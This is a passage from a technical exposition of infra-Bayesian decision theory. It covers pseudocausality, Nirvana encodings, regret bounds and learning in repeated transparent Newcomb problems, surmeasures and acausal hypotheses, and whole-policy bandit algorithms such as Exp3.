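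The argument seems reasonable for predictors that learn from an agent's behaviour, since they would have no record of how it acts in situations that never occur. It is weaker for a predictor that can run the agent's program on an imaginary full box, because that predictor can find out what the agent would do whether or not the agent would believe what it saw.

A hypothesis that fails the 2020 condition isn't necessarily a problem for an agent with fixed losses. By Appel's theorem, the encoded version of the empty-box problem is pseudocausal, because it includes the undetected false predictions that the original leaves out. It still gives every policy its true loss, so the agent can use it in place of the original without changing how it ranks the policies.

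### How likely a contradiction has to be

Both conditions require only that the agent have some chance of contradicting a harmful false prediction. Appel's 2021 version is stricter if a contradiction counts as a reward of 1, the highest ordinary reward, rather than as infinite reward. Then, for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, an agent following π′ must do at least as well when the predictor wrongly expects π as when it correctly expects π′.

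Few problems meet such a strict requirement, so Appel introduced a weaker version with a parameter x between 0 and 1. For a problem with one outcome distribution per policy, it requires that for any two policies,

probability of a contradiction ≥ x × d(ν^π, ν^π′),

where the contradiction arises when the predictor expects π and the agent follows π′. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. A false prediction that changes the outcome a great deal must therefore leave the agent a correspondingly large chance of exposing it. With x = 1, this is the strict version.

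In the opaque Newcomb's problem, a false prediction always leads to a contradiction, so the requirement holds with x = 1. In counterfactual mugging, the agent contradicts a false prediction only on heads, and the two policies have no outcomes in common, so the largest possible x is 0.5. In XOR blackmail, if the blackmailer expects the owner to refuse but the owner would pay, a letter arrives only 1% of the time. The two policies again have no outcomes in common, so x is at most 0.01. In both perfect versions of transparent Newcomb, some false predictions change the outcome completely and have no chance of leading to a contradiction, so no positive x works.

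Appel proved that if a hypothesis made up of ordinary probability distributions satisfies the requirement for some x, and ordinary rewards never exceed x, then allowing false predictions doesn't change the worst-case value of any policy. Equivalently, a contradiction has to be worth 1/x times the highest ordinary reward. For XOR blackmail this factor is 100, because the result has to cover every reward function, including that of an owner who likes receiving letters. The worst-case calculation for that problem showed that, with the usual losses, a contradiction worth no more than the best ordinary outcome is enough.

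When a problem has finitely many policies and one outcome distribution for each, the 2020 condition holds exactly when some positive x works, however small. Gelb's condition likewise sets no minimum for the chance of a contradiction. A problem can therefore pass her test even if the adversary gains, in a single episode, from a false prediction that the agent would be very unlikely to expose.

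## The theorem on optimal payoff over many episodes

Over a long series of episodes, the adversary can't keep gaining from false predictions that the agent has some chance of exposing. Each such prediction removes some probability, and when a history is removed, the losses from all its episodes no longer count. Gelb uses this to prove that, under pseudocausality, an agent that plays the encoded problem well over a long series also plays well against a real Omega.

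The theorem is the second of two steps. In the first, the agent learns, so its worst-case loss under the encoded hypothesis approaches the smallest that any policy could have. That alone doesn't guarantee a good payoff in the original problem, because the encoding may make every policy look worse than it is. The theorem addresses this problem by showing that the smallest worst-case loss under the encoding approaches L*.

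### Regret against a set of environments

Infra-Bayesian regret compares worst cases. For a policy π and a hypothesis E,

regret of π on E = (worst-case loss of π under E) − (smallest worst-case loss of any policy under E).

If E contains a single environment, this is ordinary regret. If E contains more than one, an agent can have zero regret and still miss a better payoff. In the two-lever game of Aryal and colleagues, always pulling lever 2 has the smallest worst-case loss (0.6, if a miss counts as 1), so its regret is 0. But if lever 1 pays out with probability 0.7 and lever 2 with probability 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 more per round on average than it would with lever 1.

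A stricter measure would compare the agent with the best policy for each environment in the set. Halpern and Leung, who studied weighted sets of probability measures, proposed a decision rule based on this kind of regret. Asked about the rule, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism replied that minimizing such regret doesn't combine well with learning. The closest learning problem is a bandit game in which an opponent sets the payoffs, and the approach would need an infeasible amount of data in environments where actions affect later states.

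Learnability is defined as before, but with infra-Bayesian regret instead of ordinary regret. Gelb's heaven-and-hell pair is still unlearnable, since a single environment also counts as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. The simplest learnable classes are infra-bandits, in which each action has a fixed set of possible outcome distributions and the adversary picks one of them every round. The agent can learn such a class by playing the action with the lowest average loss so far and testing the others less and less often. The adversary can't keep an action's average loss above that action's worst-case expected loss for long, so the agent's average loss ends up no higher than the lowest of these worst cases.

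Kosoy proved a similar result for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. Neither result covers transitions in which probability vanishes. For supra-POMDPs, she has said that vanishing regret is easy to achieve if its rate doesn't matter. The agent can treat whole policies as the options in Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm for payoffs that an opponent controls. (For hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, derived explicit rates.)

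Kosoy and Appel's result that the best policy under a prior learns any learnable class has a short proof. A policy's weighted regret is the sum of its regrets on each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. A family of policies (one for each γ) that learns the class has weighted regret that goes to zero. The best policy under the prior has the smallest weighted regret, so its weighted regret goes to zero too. Its regret on a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most its weighted regret divided by w, so that also goes to zero. However, its regret on a hypothesis with a weight of 1% may be up to 100 times its weighted regret. Kosoy finds this acceptable because low weights usually belong to complex hypotheses, which should take longer to learn.

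Low regret restricts an agent's behaviour only in environments that fit one of its hypotheses. Suppose action Y adds a loss of 1 per round, action X adds none, and the agent also loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 rather than a 0. All of the agent's hypotheses are infra-bandits. It plays Y for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and X from then on. This policy has low regret on every hypothesis. Under hypotheses that give the adversary limited control over the observations, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. Under those that give it complete control, the adversary would show a 1 every round, for a loss of 10 per round, because alternating causes an average loss of only 6. Yet if the real environment alternates forever, the agent always plays Y, the worse action. Similarly, an agent benefits from Gelb's theorem only if Omega's actual rule is among its hypotheses.

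### What the theorem states

The true loss of an overall policy for a series of episodes is its expected loss when Omega correctly predicts the agent's policy in every episode. Its encoded loss is its worst-case loss under the supra-POMDP. Both losses weight episode k, counting from 0, by (1 − γ)γ^k. The lowest true loss is L*, which the agent gets by repeating an optimal single-episode policy.

If the Newcombian problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1:

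- The lowest encoded loss approaches L*.
- If a family of policies has regret on the encoding that goes to zero, its true loss approaches L*.

The converse of the second statement is false, because a policy can be optimal against the real Omega and still have a high encoded loss. In the variant of the full-box problem where Box A holds $1 million, both (1,1) and (2,1) are optimal against the real Omega, but only (2,1) has a low encoded loss. An agent with low regret on the encoding therefore has to avoid (1,1).

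### The proof

A policy's encoded loss is never below its true loss. At the start of each episode, the adversary can hard-code the policy the agent is about to follow, since the overall policy and the history determine it. No probability vanishes then, and the agent incurs the policy's true loss. The encoded loss is the maximum over all the adversary's strategies, including this one, so it is at least as large as the true loss. In particular, no policy has an encoded loss below L*.

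The last step is to find one policy whose encoded loss gets close to L*. Suppose that in every episode the agent follows the same optimal policy π*, which meets the pseudocausality condition. If the adversary hard-codes a policy π, the probability remaining at the end of the episode is the probability ν^π assigns to outcomes compatible with π*. If no probability vanishes, pseudocausality ensures that the agent's loss for the episode is exactly L*.

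So a harmful prediction, meaning one that raises the loss for the episode above L*, must make some probability vanish. Let q (Gelb's α) be the largest fraction of the probability that any harmful prediction leaves. There are only finitely many policies to predict, and each harmful prediction leaves a fraction below 1, so q is below 1. With infinitely many policies, the fractions could come arbitrarily close to 1, and this step of the proof would fail.

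In four of the five standard problems that satisfy the condition, the adversary has no harmful predictions against the optimal policy, so the encoded loss is L* from the first episode. The exception is the noisy full-box version of transparent Newcomb.

Suppose the adversary makes m harmful predictions over the series. At most q^m of the probability remains, and no history has a loss above 1, so the encoded loss is at most

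q^m.

There is also a second limit. Early episodes have the most weight, so the adversary does best to make its harmful predictions in the first m episodes. Even if the agent loses 1 in each of those and L* in each of the rest, its loss is at most

(1 − γ^m) + γ^m L*.

Many harmful predictions leave the adversary with almost no probability, while a few affect only a small part of a long series. A cutoff M separates the two cases. With M or more harmful predictions, the encoded loss is at most q^M. With fewer, it is at most (1 − γ^M) + γ^M L*, which approaches L* as γ approaches 1 with M held fixed. Since a large enough M makes q^M as small as we like, the limit of the encoded loss can't exceed L*. Gelb leaves this last calculation to the reader.

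The second statement of the theorem now follows. For any family of policies,

L* ≤ true loss ≤ encoded loss = lowest encoded loss + regret on the encoding.

The lowest encoded loss approaches L*, and if the regret goes to zero, the true loss has to approach L* as well.

### How fast the guarantee improves

The theorem doesn't include a rate, but one can derive it from the proof by letting the cutoff grow with the horizon. Let M be ln(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − q), rounded up. Because q is at most e^(−(1−q)), this makes q^M at most 1 − γ. The other bound exceeds L* by at most 1 − γ^M, which is no more than M(1 − γ). The lowest encoded loss is therefore above L* by at most M(1 − γ), which is of order

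(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − q).

With γ = 0.999 and q = 0.9, for example, M is 70 and the excess is at most 0.07.

This calculation, like the proof, treats the number of harmful predictions, m, as fixed, but it may differ between histories because the adversary can react to earlier episodes. A different way of counting allows for this and removes the logarithm. The series starts with a total probability of 1. Each harmful prediction destroys at least a fraction 1 − q of the probability present when the adversary makes it, and the total destroyed can't exceed 1. The sum of the probability present at every harmful prediction, over all episodes and histories, is therefore at most 1/(1 − q). Each episode has a weight of at most 1 − γ and a loss of at most 1, so harmful predictions add at most (1 − γ)/(1 − q) to the encoded loss. All other predictions together add at most L*.

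Combined with the inequalities at the end of the proof, this gives a bound on the agent's regret against the real Omega:

true loss − L* ≤ regret on the encoding + (1 − γ)/(1 − q).

For γ = 0.999 and q = 0.9, the last term is 0.01. If the series has n equally weighted episodes, the same argument works with 1/n in place of 1 − γ.

The first term depends on how well the agent learns, so a better algorithm can reduce it. The second term comes from the encoding and shrinks only if the series gets longer or harmful predictions become easier to expose.

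### The noisy full-box problem

In this problem, Omega follows the full-box rule but fills Box B by mistake with probability ε. The optimal policies, (1,1) and (2,1), have a loss of 0.001. An agent that follows (2,2) gets $1,001,000 with probability ε and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. That average reaches $1 million at ε = 0.999, so the problem requires a smaller ε.

With ε = 0.01, a single episode has the following encoded losses. A dash means that all the probability vanishes.

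| Agent's policy | Prediction (1,1) | Prediction (1,2) | Prediction (2,1) | Prediction (2,2) | Worst-case loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.001 | – | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| (1,2) | – | 0.990 | – | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| (2,1) | 0.001 | – | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| (2,2) | – | 0 | – | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In one episode, the encoding is almost as unhelpful as in the version without noise. The worst prediction for both (2,1) and (2,2) is (2,2), which leaves the box empty 99% of the time, and both policies have an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989. In the remaining 1% of cases, the box is full, and an agent that follows (2,2) takes both boxes and gets the lowest possible loss. If the agent follows (2,1) instead, it contradicts the prediction and that 1% of the probability vanishes, which has the same effect on the expected loss.

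A second episode breaks the tie. If the adversary predicts (2,2) both times, an agent that follows (2,1) contradicts the prediction unless the box is empty in both episodes. The box is empty both times with probability 0.99², so the agent's mean loss per episode is 0.99² × 0.999 = 0.979. An agent that follows (2,2) never contradicts the prediction, and its mean loss stays at 0.989 for any number of episodes.

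Over n episodes, the adversary's best strategy against (2,1) is to predict (2,2) falsely in some number m of them and to predict correctly in the others. The surviving probability is (1 − ε)^m. Every surviving history has a loss of 0.999 in the m episodes with false predictions and 0.001 in the rest, so the encoded loss is the maximum over m of

(1 − ε)^m × (0.999m + 0.001(n − m)) / n.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the encoded loss is largest when m is just under 100. About 37% of the probability survives and the mean loss is about 0.1, so the encoded loss is 0.037. The corresponding figure for (2,2) is still 0.989. If the adversary instead predicted (2,2) in all 1,000 episodes, the surviving probability would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the encoded loss would be practically zero.

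An agent with no regret on this encoding has a true loss of at most 0.037, so it follows a policy of two-boxing on a full box in fewer than 4% of episodes on average. The general bounds are looser than the actual excess of 0.036. Since 1 − q = ε here, the bound without the logarithm allows an excess of 1/(nε) = 0.1, and the bound with the logarithm allows about 0.69.

The next table gives the encoded loss of (2,1) for other error rates and numbers of episodes.

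| Error rate ε | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.904 | 0.367 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.367 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The loss depends almost entirely on εn, the expected number of mistakes if Omega predicted (2,2) every time. If the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the agent needs ten times as many episodes for the same guarantee. In a series much shorter than 1/ε episodes, the adversary can predict (2,2) throughout and lose little probability. In a longer series, it does best with roughly 1/ε false predictions, which give an encoded loss of about 0.37/(εn) on top of L*. At an error rate of one in a million, the agent needs about 10 million episodes to bring this loss down to 0.037.

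For any positive ε, the encoded loss eventually falls to 0.001, but at ε = 0 it stays at 0.999. Gelb's condition therefore separates two problems that an agent could hardly distinguish in practice. At an error rate of one in a million, the problem is pseudocausal, but an agent that plays 1,000 episodes still gets almost no useful guarantee.

At the bottom right of the table, with ε = 0.01 and more than about 99,000 episodes, the encoded loss equals L* exactly, because the adversary maximizes the loss by making no false predictions. A single false prediction would raise the loss in that episode by 0.998, but it would reduce the unavoidable loss of 0.001 in each of the other episodes by 1%, and over this many episodes the total reduction is larger than the increase. If L* were zero, a false prediction would not reduce the loss in other episodes, so the adversary would always make some.

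All these figures are guarantees. If Omega follows its rule, an agent that plays (2,1) has a loss of 0.001 from the first episode, whatever ε is. The length of the series matters because it determines whether the encoding gives the agent a reason to choose (2,1) over (2,2).

### When the condition fails

For this encoding, pseudocausality is also necessary. Gelb's theorem doesn't include this converse, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

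Suppose a problem isn't pseudocausal, and the agent follows any single-episode policy. If the policy isn't optimal, the adversary can predict it correctly, so no probability vanishes and the loss is above L*. If the policy is optimal, it must fail the pseudocausality condition, so there is some worse policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with the optimal one. The adversary can predict that worse policy instead. Again no probability vanishes, and the agent gets the worse policy's loss.

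Either way, the agent's expected loss for the episode is at least the lowest loss above L* that any policy has when Omega predicts it correctly. The adversary can do this in every episode, whatever the agent has learned, because it knows which policy the agent will follow next and loses no probability in doing so. The lowest encoded loss therefore stays above L* by a fixed amount for every γ and every number of episodes. In the full-box problem with a perfect predictor, the possible losses are 0, 0.999 and 1, so the encoded loss is never below 0.999.

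In general, the lowest encoded loss converges to the smallest worst-case loss of any policy, where the worst case is taken over the predictions that an agent following the policy has no chance of contradicting. The proof of the theorem still works with this limit in place of L*, since any prediction that raises the chosen policy's loss above the limit must make some probability zero. The limit equals L* exactly when the problem is pseudocausal.

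The converse concerns the worst case under one hypothesis, which includes false predictions that a real Omega never makes, so it doesn't show that every learner fails on such problems. An agent could get the best payoff by luck, or by learning in a way that doesn't rely on this encoding.

A simple learner succeeds in the full-box problem by following each of the four policies for one episode and then repeating one with the lowest loss. Omega predicts the policy for the current episode, so the four trials have losses of 0, 1, 0 and 0.999, and after that the learner always wins the million. Over 1,000 episodes its mean loss is about 0.002, while the encoding can't guarantee a loss below 0.999. If chance affects the outcomes, the learner has to try each policy many times, but the trials can take up a shrinking share of the episodes as the series gets longer. Its regret therefore goes to zero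 on every repeated Newcombian problem of a given finite size, whether or not the problem is pseudocausal.

Kosoy has dismissed this kind of approach as blind trial and error that misses the point of learning to exploit regularities in the world. Even a small problem can require many trials. With ten possible signals and two actions, the agent has to try all 1,024 policies, and the results of one don't help it predict the results of another. An agent with a hypothesis about Omega's rule could work out the best policy without trying them all.

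Kosoy also suspects that an impossibility theorem holds for learning in problems that aren't pseudocausal, though she gave no proof. Such a theorem would have to require more of the agent than regret that eventually goes to zero over repeated episodes, because trial and error already achieves that. For example, it might require the agent to find the best policy in far fewer episodes than there are policies, or it might apply to settings where the agent can't start over.

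## Predictors outside the condition and three ways to represent them

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the agent can never show that the prediction that hurts it is false. An agent that follows (2,1) would one-box only if it saw a full box, and it never sees one if the adversary hard-codes the prediction (2,2). According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, an agent with this encoding learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

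Kosoy and Appel described the same lock-out in 2020 and found three ways to avoid it. The first is to have the agent sometimes act against its intention, in a way that Omega foresees. The second is to treat a contradiction as possible even when its probability is zero. The third is to stop describing hypotheses as sets of environments.

### Exploration that Omega foresees

In the version with exploration, the agent has a deterministic intended policy and always knows what it intended. In each episode, with a small probability ε, a coin flip makes it explore by doing the opposite of what it intended. Omega foresees the result of the flip, so it still fills Box B if and only if it expects the agent to actually one-box on seeing it full. The adversary hard-codes a prediction of the agent's intentions. If the agent sees the box and forms a different intention from the predicted one, it goes to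 Nirvana.

Suppose the agent intends (2,1) and the adversary hard-codes (2,2). When the coin flip results in exploration, Omega expects the agent to reverse a supposed intention to take both boxes, so it fills Box B. The agent sees that Box B is full and intends to take only that box. This intention contradicts the prediction and sends the agent to Nirvana, even though the coin flip makes it take both boxes.

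Whatever the prediction, the box is full on one result of the coin and empty on the other, so the agent has some chance of facing each situation. Because reward in Nirvana is infinite, that chance is enough to deter the adversary from any false prediction. Correct predictions give the following payoffs.

| Intended policy | Ordinary episode | Exploring episode | Average for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
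| (1,1) | full box, takes it alone: $1,000,000 | empty box, takes both: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| (1,2) | empty box, takes it alone: $0 | full box, takes it alone: $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| (2,1) | full box, takes it alone: $1,000,000 | empty box, takes it alone: $0 | $990,000 |
| (2,2) | empty box, takes both: $1,000 | full box, takes it alone: $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The agent again does best by intending to one-box on a full box, but exploration costs it almost $10,000 per episode. Exploration also breaks the tie between (1,1) and (2,1), because an agent that intends to take only the empty box also gets the $1,000 in Box A when it explores.

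Exploration would not help if Omega ignored it. If Omega responded only to the intended policy, a prediction of (2,2) would leave Box B empty in every episode. The coin would change which boxes the agent took, but the agent would never see Box B full.

The hypothesis also assumes that Omega can be wrong about the agent's intentions but not about the coin or its effect. If the adversary could hard-code Omega to believe that the agent takes both boxes when it sees a full box, even when exploring, the box would be empty whichever way the coin landed, and the agent would again never find it full.

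Kosoy and Appel also separate intention from action in this way in the Troll Bridge problem, where an agent that crosses a bridge only because it is exploring gets blown up. An agent that intends to cross has a small chance of staying on the shore, and one that intends to stay has a small chance of being blown up, so the agent crosses.

### Why the limit of smaller and smaller noise fails

If Omega makes mistakes in both directions with positive probability, infinite reward already deters every false prediction. One could then perhaps treat a perfect predictor as the limit of noisy ones. Kosoy and Appel tried this with an Omega whose error rate ε is unknown but above 0 and at most 0.01. The result depends on when one takes the limit.

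Suppose we take the limit of the environments themselves. With (2,2) hard-coded, each environment shows the agent a full box with probability ε, so as ε shrinks, the environments converge to one in which the box is always empty. An agent that follows (2,1) has some chance of Nirvana in every environment in the sequence, so its expected reward there is infinite. In the limit it has no chance of Nirvana, and its expected reward is $1,000. The adversary chooses the limit, which brings back the lock-out.

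One can instead first remove every distribution that gives Nirvana a positive probability. For the policy (2,1), this leaves the distributions in which Omega predicts the policy correctly and the agent finds a full box with probability 1 − ε. In the limit, the agent finds a full box with certainty, which is the right answer. But the resulting hypothesis fails the 2020 pseudocausality condition, so no set of ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent it.

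The problem comes from the usual distance between probability measures, under which an outcome with probability one in a billion is almost the same as an impossible one. The two are completely different for an agent that expects infinite reward from that outcome.

### Surmeasures

Kosoy and Appel therefore extend each measure to a surmeasure, which also labels every history that ends in Nirvana "possible" or "impossible". Such a history must be labelled possible if its probability is positive, but can have either label if its probability is zero. If a history with probability zero is labelled possible, its probability is written 0⁺, an infinitesimal amount. Any possible Nirvana counts as infinite reward, so the adversary avoids it.

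The distance between two surmeasures is

max(ordinary distance, γ^t),

where γ is below 1 and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one and impossible under the other. (If the labels all agree, only the ordinary distance counts.) Suppose that history has length 2 and γ is 0.9. The noisy environments with (2,2) hard-coded, played against (2,1), then stay at least 0.81 away from the limit without Nirvana, however small ε becomes. They converge instead to a surmeasure in which the box is empty with probability 1 and a full box followed by Nirvana has probability 0⁺.

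Another way to block the unwanted limit is to require that, for each Nirvana history, the set of measures that give it positive probability is closed, so that no sequence inside the set converges to a point outside it. Theorem 1 of the 2020 post shows that the new distance produces the same notion of convergence as this requirement. Adding the missing limits, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions, then produces exactly the surmeasures.

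Surmeasures recover the best policy because every false prediction now comes with a possible Nirvana. This leaves the adversary only correct predictions, so (1,1) and (2,1) come out best. In effect, surmeasures cross out all the false predictions, as a critic accused the Nirvana encoding of doing. The criticism applies less well to ordinary measures, which still let the adversary use some false predictions.

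The agent also cannot learn from evidence which label is correct. Two hypotheses that differ only in whether a history has probability 0⁺ or is impossible assign the same probability to every record the agent could collect, over any number of episodes. By contrast, the agent could usually detect an error rate of 0.001 within a few thousand episodes if it kept giving Omega chances to err. The labels also have no effect unless rewards can be infinite, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing measurable to the expected value. They would therefore make no difference in the 2025 encoding, where a contradiction counts only as a loss of 0.

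### Acausal hypotheses without environments

The agent can also use an acausal hypothesis directly, without Nirvana or an underlying set of environments. For the perfect full-box problem, this hypothesis gives each policy only the distribution that results from a correct prediction. Since each policy has just one distribution, its worst-case value is its true value.

The update rule still works. Let the reward be 1 minus the loss, and suppose the agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty box, but it sees a full one. If it one-boxes, its policy is (2,1), under which a full box has probability 1, and the reward is 1. If it two-boxes, its policy is (2,2), under which a full box has probability 0. The measure on the full-box branch is then zero, so the reward is just the constant for the empty-box branch, 0.001. The agent therefore one-boxes, as it planned. Kosoy and Appel's consistency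 theorem also covers acausal hypotheses.

An acausal hypothesis has to meet only a few conditions. Each policy needs at least one distribution, the scale factors and constants must be bounded, the agent's choices must matter to some extent, and the hypothesis must satisfy a continuity condition on influence from the distant future. One can add whatever else the theory requires without changing how the policies rank, because doing so rescales and shifts every policy's value in the same way.

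This approach drops the assumption that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The hypothesis must take the agent's whole policy as an input, and the agent must compare whole policies, as the program by Aryal and colleagues does in Newcomb's problem.

Theorem 3.2 connects acausal hypotheses to surmeasures. Any acausal hypothesis can be turned into a set of environments with infinitesimal chances by adding a possible Nirvana wherever the agent might depart from the predicted policy. Removing everything with a possible Nirvana then recovers the original hypothesis exactly. In the other direction, removing Nirvana from any hypothesis of the second kind leaves an acausal one. (The theorem concerns policies specified up to some finite time, and a separate theorem extends the hypotheses to complete policies.)

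The two repairs are therefore different notations for the same beliefs. A further result shows that choosing between them does not affect the agent's decisions, because two hypotheses give every policy the same worst-case value under every reward function exactly when their Nirvana-free parts are identical. One can therefore drop Nirvana or keep environments, though keeping environments requires infinitesimals. Anticipated exploration is not equivalent to either repair, because it changes the payoffs.

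### Infinite reward or a reward of 1 forever

Surmeasures require infinite reward. In the milder version of Nirvana, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, how likely a contradiction must be depends on how much the agent could lose.

Suppose a policy is worth v when Omega predicts it correctly. A false prediction has a chance p of being contradicted and otherwise gives an average reward of w, which is less than v. If Nirvana is worth 1 in total, the adversary gains from the false prediction when (1 − p)w + p is less than v.

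| What a contradiction is worth | Chance of contradiction needed in one episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least (v − w)/(1 − w) |
| infinite, with ordinary measures | any positive probability |
| infinite, with surmeasures | 0⁺ is enough |

With v = 0.8 and w = 0.3, for example, a reward of 1 deters the adversary only if the chance of a contradiction is at least 71%. A late contradiction is also worth less, because the agent has already collected ordinary rewards and later rewards are discounted.

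Appel later illustrated the problem with an agent that dies in ancient Egypt. The god Anubis judges it only by what it would do in a very unlikely situation in the afterlife, and sends it either to the afterlife or to be devoured. A false prediction could make the agent lose nearly everything, while the chance to expose it adds only about ε to the expected reward. An infinite reward for exposing the false prediction would outweigh this loss for any positive ε.

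Infinite reward complicates the rest of the theory, however. The full mathematics allows measures with negative parts, and a negative amount of Nirvana would be worth minus infinity, so Kosoy and Appel have to exclude it. When the agent updates, infinite reward on a ruled-out branch could enter the constant and outweigh everything else, so they remove that too. Mixing several causal hypotheses into a prior can break one of the conditions on hypotheses, so they remove Nirvana before mixing and put it back afterwards. They expected all these complications to disappear if Nirvana had a reward of 1 instead.

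In 2021, Appel found another problem with hypotheses that assign probabilities to the agent's own policy. When the agent evaluates a policy, it counts any probability assigned to other policies as a contradiction. Suppose one distribution in the hypothesis gives the policy probability 1 and an expected payoff of 0.8, while another gives it probability 0.3 and an expected payoff of 0.1 if the agent follows it. If a contradiction is worth 1, the policy's value under the second distribution is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. The agent uses this value because it plans for the worst case, and 0.73 is lower than 0.8. If a contradiction is worth infinity, the value under the second distribution is infinite, so the agent ignores it and the policy appears to be worth 0.8. If every distribution gave the policy a probability below 1, the policy would appear infinitely good.

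### Predictors that look arbitrarily far ahead

None of the three repairs helps with a predictor whose present behaviour depends on the agent's choices arbitrarily far in the future. Such a predictor violates a continuity condition that Kosoy and Appel require every hypothesis to satisfy, including acausal ones.

The condition requires that when two policies are close, their sets of distributions are close too. The distance between two policies is γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest history after which they act differently, so policies that differ only in the far future are close. The distance between two sets is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the other set. Histories that differ only at late times also count as close.

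Suppose Omega fills the box in each round only if it predicts that the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. Changing the policy at round 1,000,000 then has no effect before about round 999,900. This is a small change in the distribution over histories, so the condition allows it.

Now suppose Omega fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever. A policy that one-boxes for n rounds and then switches to two-boxing gets arbitrarily close to the policy of always one-boxing as n grows. But for every n, the box is empty in the first round under the switching policy and full under the other, so the condition fails.

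Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, Omega might fill an opaque box in every round as long as the agent will one-box in at least one round, however late. An agent that one-boxes only once gets $1,000,000 in that round and $1,001,000 in every other round. With discounting, it always gains by postponing the round in which it one-boxes. But if it postpones that round forever, the box is always empty and it gets only $1,000 each time. Kosoy and Appel use the continuity condition to prove that a best policy exists. They also need the condition to reconstruct a hypothesis from what that hypothesis implies about policies specified for a finite time. In effect, continuity requires that an agent can discover roughly how a predictor behaves by committing itself for a limited period.

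A hypothesis that contains several policy-dependent environments needs a common limit on their foresight. For any δ > 0, there must be a time such that policy changes made only after it shift the present probabilities by at most δ in every environment. Any finite set of continuous environments satisfies this. An infinite set containing an Omega that looks one round ahead, another that looks two rounds ahead, and so on does not, because for any limit, some Omega in the set looks further. The agent can still treat these Omegas as separate hypotheses and give each one a prior weight.

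The continuity condition and pseudocausality are independent. In the repeated full-box problem, a perfect Omega considers only the policy for the current episode, so the problem satisfies the continuity condition even though it isn't pseudocausal.

### Representation and learning

Kosoy and Appel's theorem on updateless choice converts policy-dependent environments into acausal hypotheses, so it covers perfect transparent Newcomb as well as the pseudocausal problems. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that their solutions to individual problems were "cheating, in a sense", because they assumed the agent already had the correct hypothesis. They were more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

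Being able to represent a policy as optimal is a weak achievement in this theory. The 2020 post proves it for a one-shot problem with finitely many states, in which the agent sees an observation that may depend on the state and then acts. Take any policy π that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. Give each policy π′ the value

min over states s of (payoff of π′ in s − payoff of π in s).

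The policy π has value 0. Any policy with different payoffs does worse than π in at least one state, so its value is negative. After rescaling, this rule corresponds to an infra-Bayesian hypothesis under which π is best. A hypothesis that favours the right policy therefore exists in a great many cases, and its existence doesn't show that an agent could learn to rely on it from experience.

Anticipated exploration gives a learning guarantee even when missing probability replaces infinite reward. Any harmful false prediction now loses at least a fraction ε of its probability. By the counting argument for pseudocausal problems, such predictions add at most 1/(εn) to the mean loss over n episodes. Exploration adds slightly less than ε. If the agent sets ε to 1/√n, these losses total at most 2/√n. Over 10,000 episodes, for example, the agent explores 1% of the time and the total is at most 0.02,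 plus its regret on the encoded problem. An agent that learns the encoding can therefore approach the best payoff in the full-box problem if Omega foresees the coin and treats it as the hypothesis describes.

Acausal hypotheses and surmeasures have no comparable guarantee of their own, but Kosoy and Appel's result that the best policy under a prior learns any learnable class still applies to them. Trial and error can learn repeated problems of a fixed finite size, so the best policy under a prior over acausal hypotheses describing such problems must learn them too, including the perfect full-box problem. The result gives no reason to expect this policy to learn faster than trial and error, and the result doesn't extend to predictors in an environment where the agent can't start over.

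## Algorithms, regret bounds and experiments

The best policy under a prior learns any learnable class, but it is usually infeasible to compute. Researchers have proved explicit regret bounds for narrower classes of hypotheses. Some of these bounds cover predictors if each episode starts afresh and the predictor responds to the policy the agent uses in that episode.

### Whole policies as the arms of a bandit

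The simplest method ignores what happens inside an episode and runs the bandit algorithm Exp3 with each single-episode policy as an arm, meaning one of the options it can pick:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follow it to the end.
3. Divide the episode's loss by the probability of drawing that policy. This makes up for the fact that the agent rarely tries unlikely policies.
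4. Multiply the policy's weight by exp(−η × the result), where η is a small learning rate, and go back to step 2.

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, only the policies (1,1) and (2,1) have a loss of 0. If Omega reads the policy drawn for the episode, the weights of these two never fall, while any other policy's weight falls whenever the agent draws it. The agent therefore learns to one-box on a full box in almost every episode. It keeps choosing at random between (1,1) and (2,1), since their losses never differ. Like simpler forms of trial and error, Exp3 succeeds here even though the problem isn't pseudocausal, because its calculations never involve false predictions.

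Exp3 fails if Omega reads only the policy probabilities and fills Box B with a probability equal to the combined probability of (1,1) and (2,1). The contents then don't depend on which policy the agent draws. Policy (2,2) pays $1,000 more than (2,1) when the box is full and the same when it is empty, so the weights drift towards (2,2). A value-based learner drifts towards two-boxing in the opaque problem for the same reason. The drift is slow because $1,000 is only a thousandth of the range of payoffs, and it may take millions of episodes to show in Exp3's weights.

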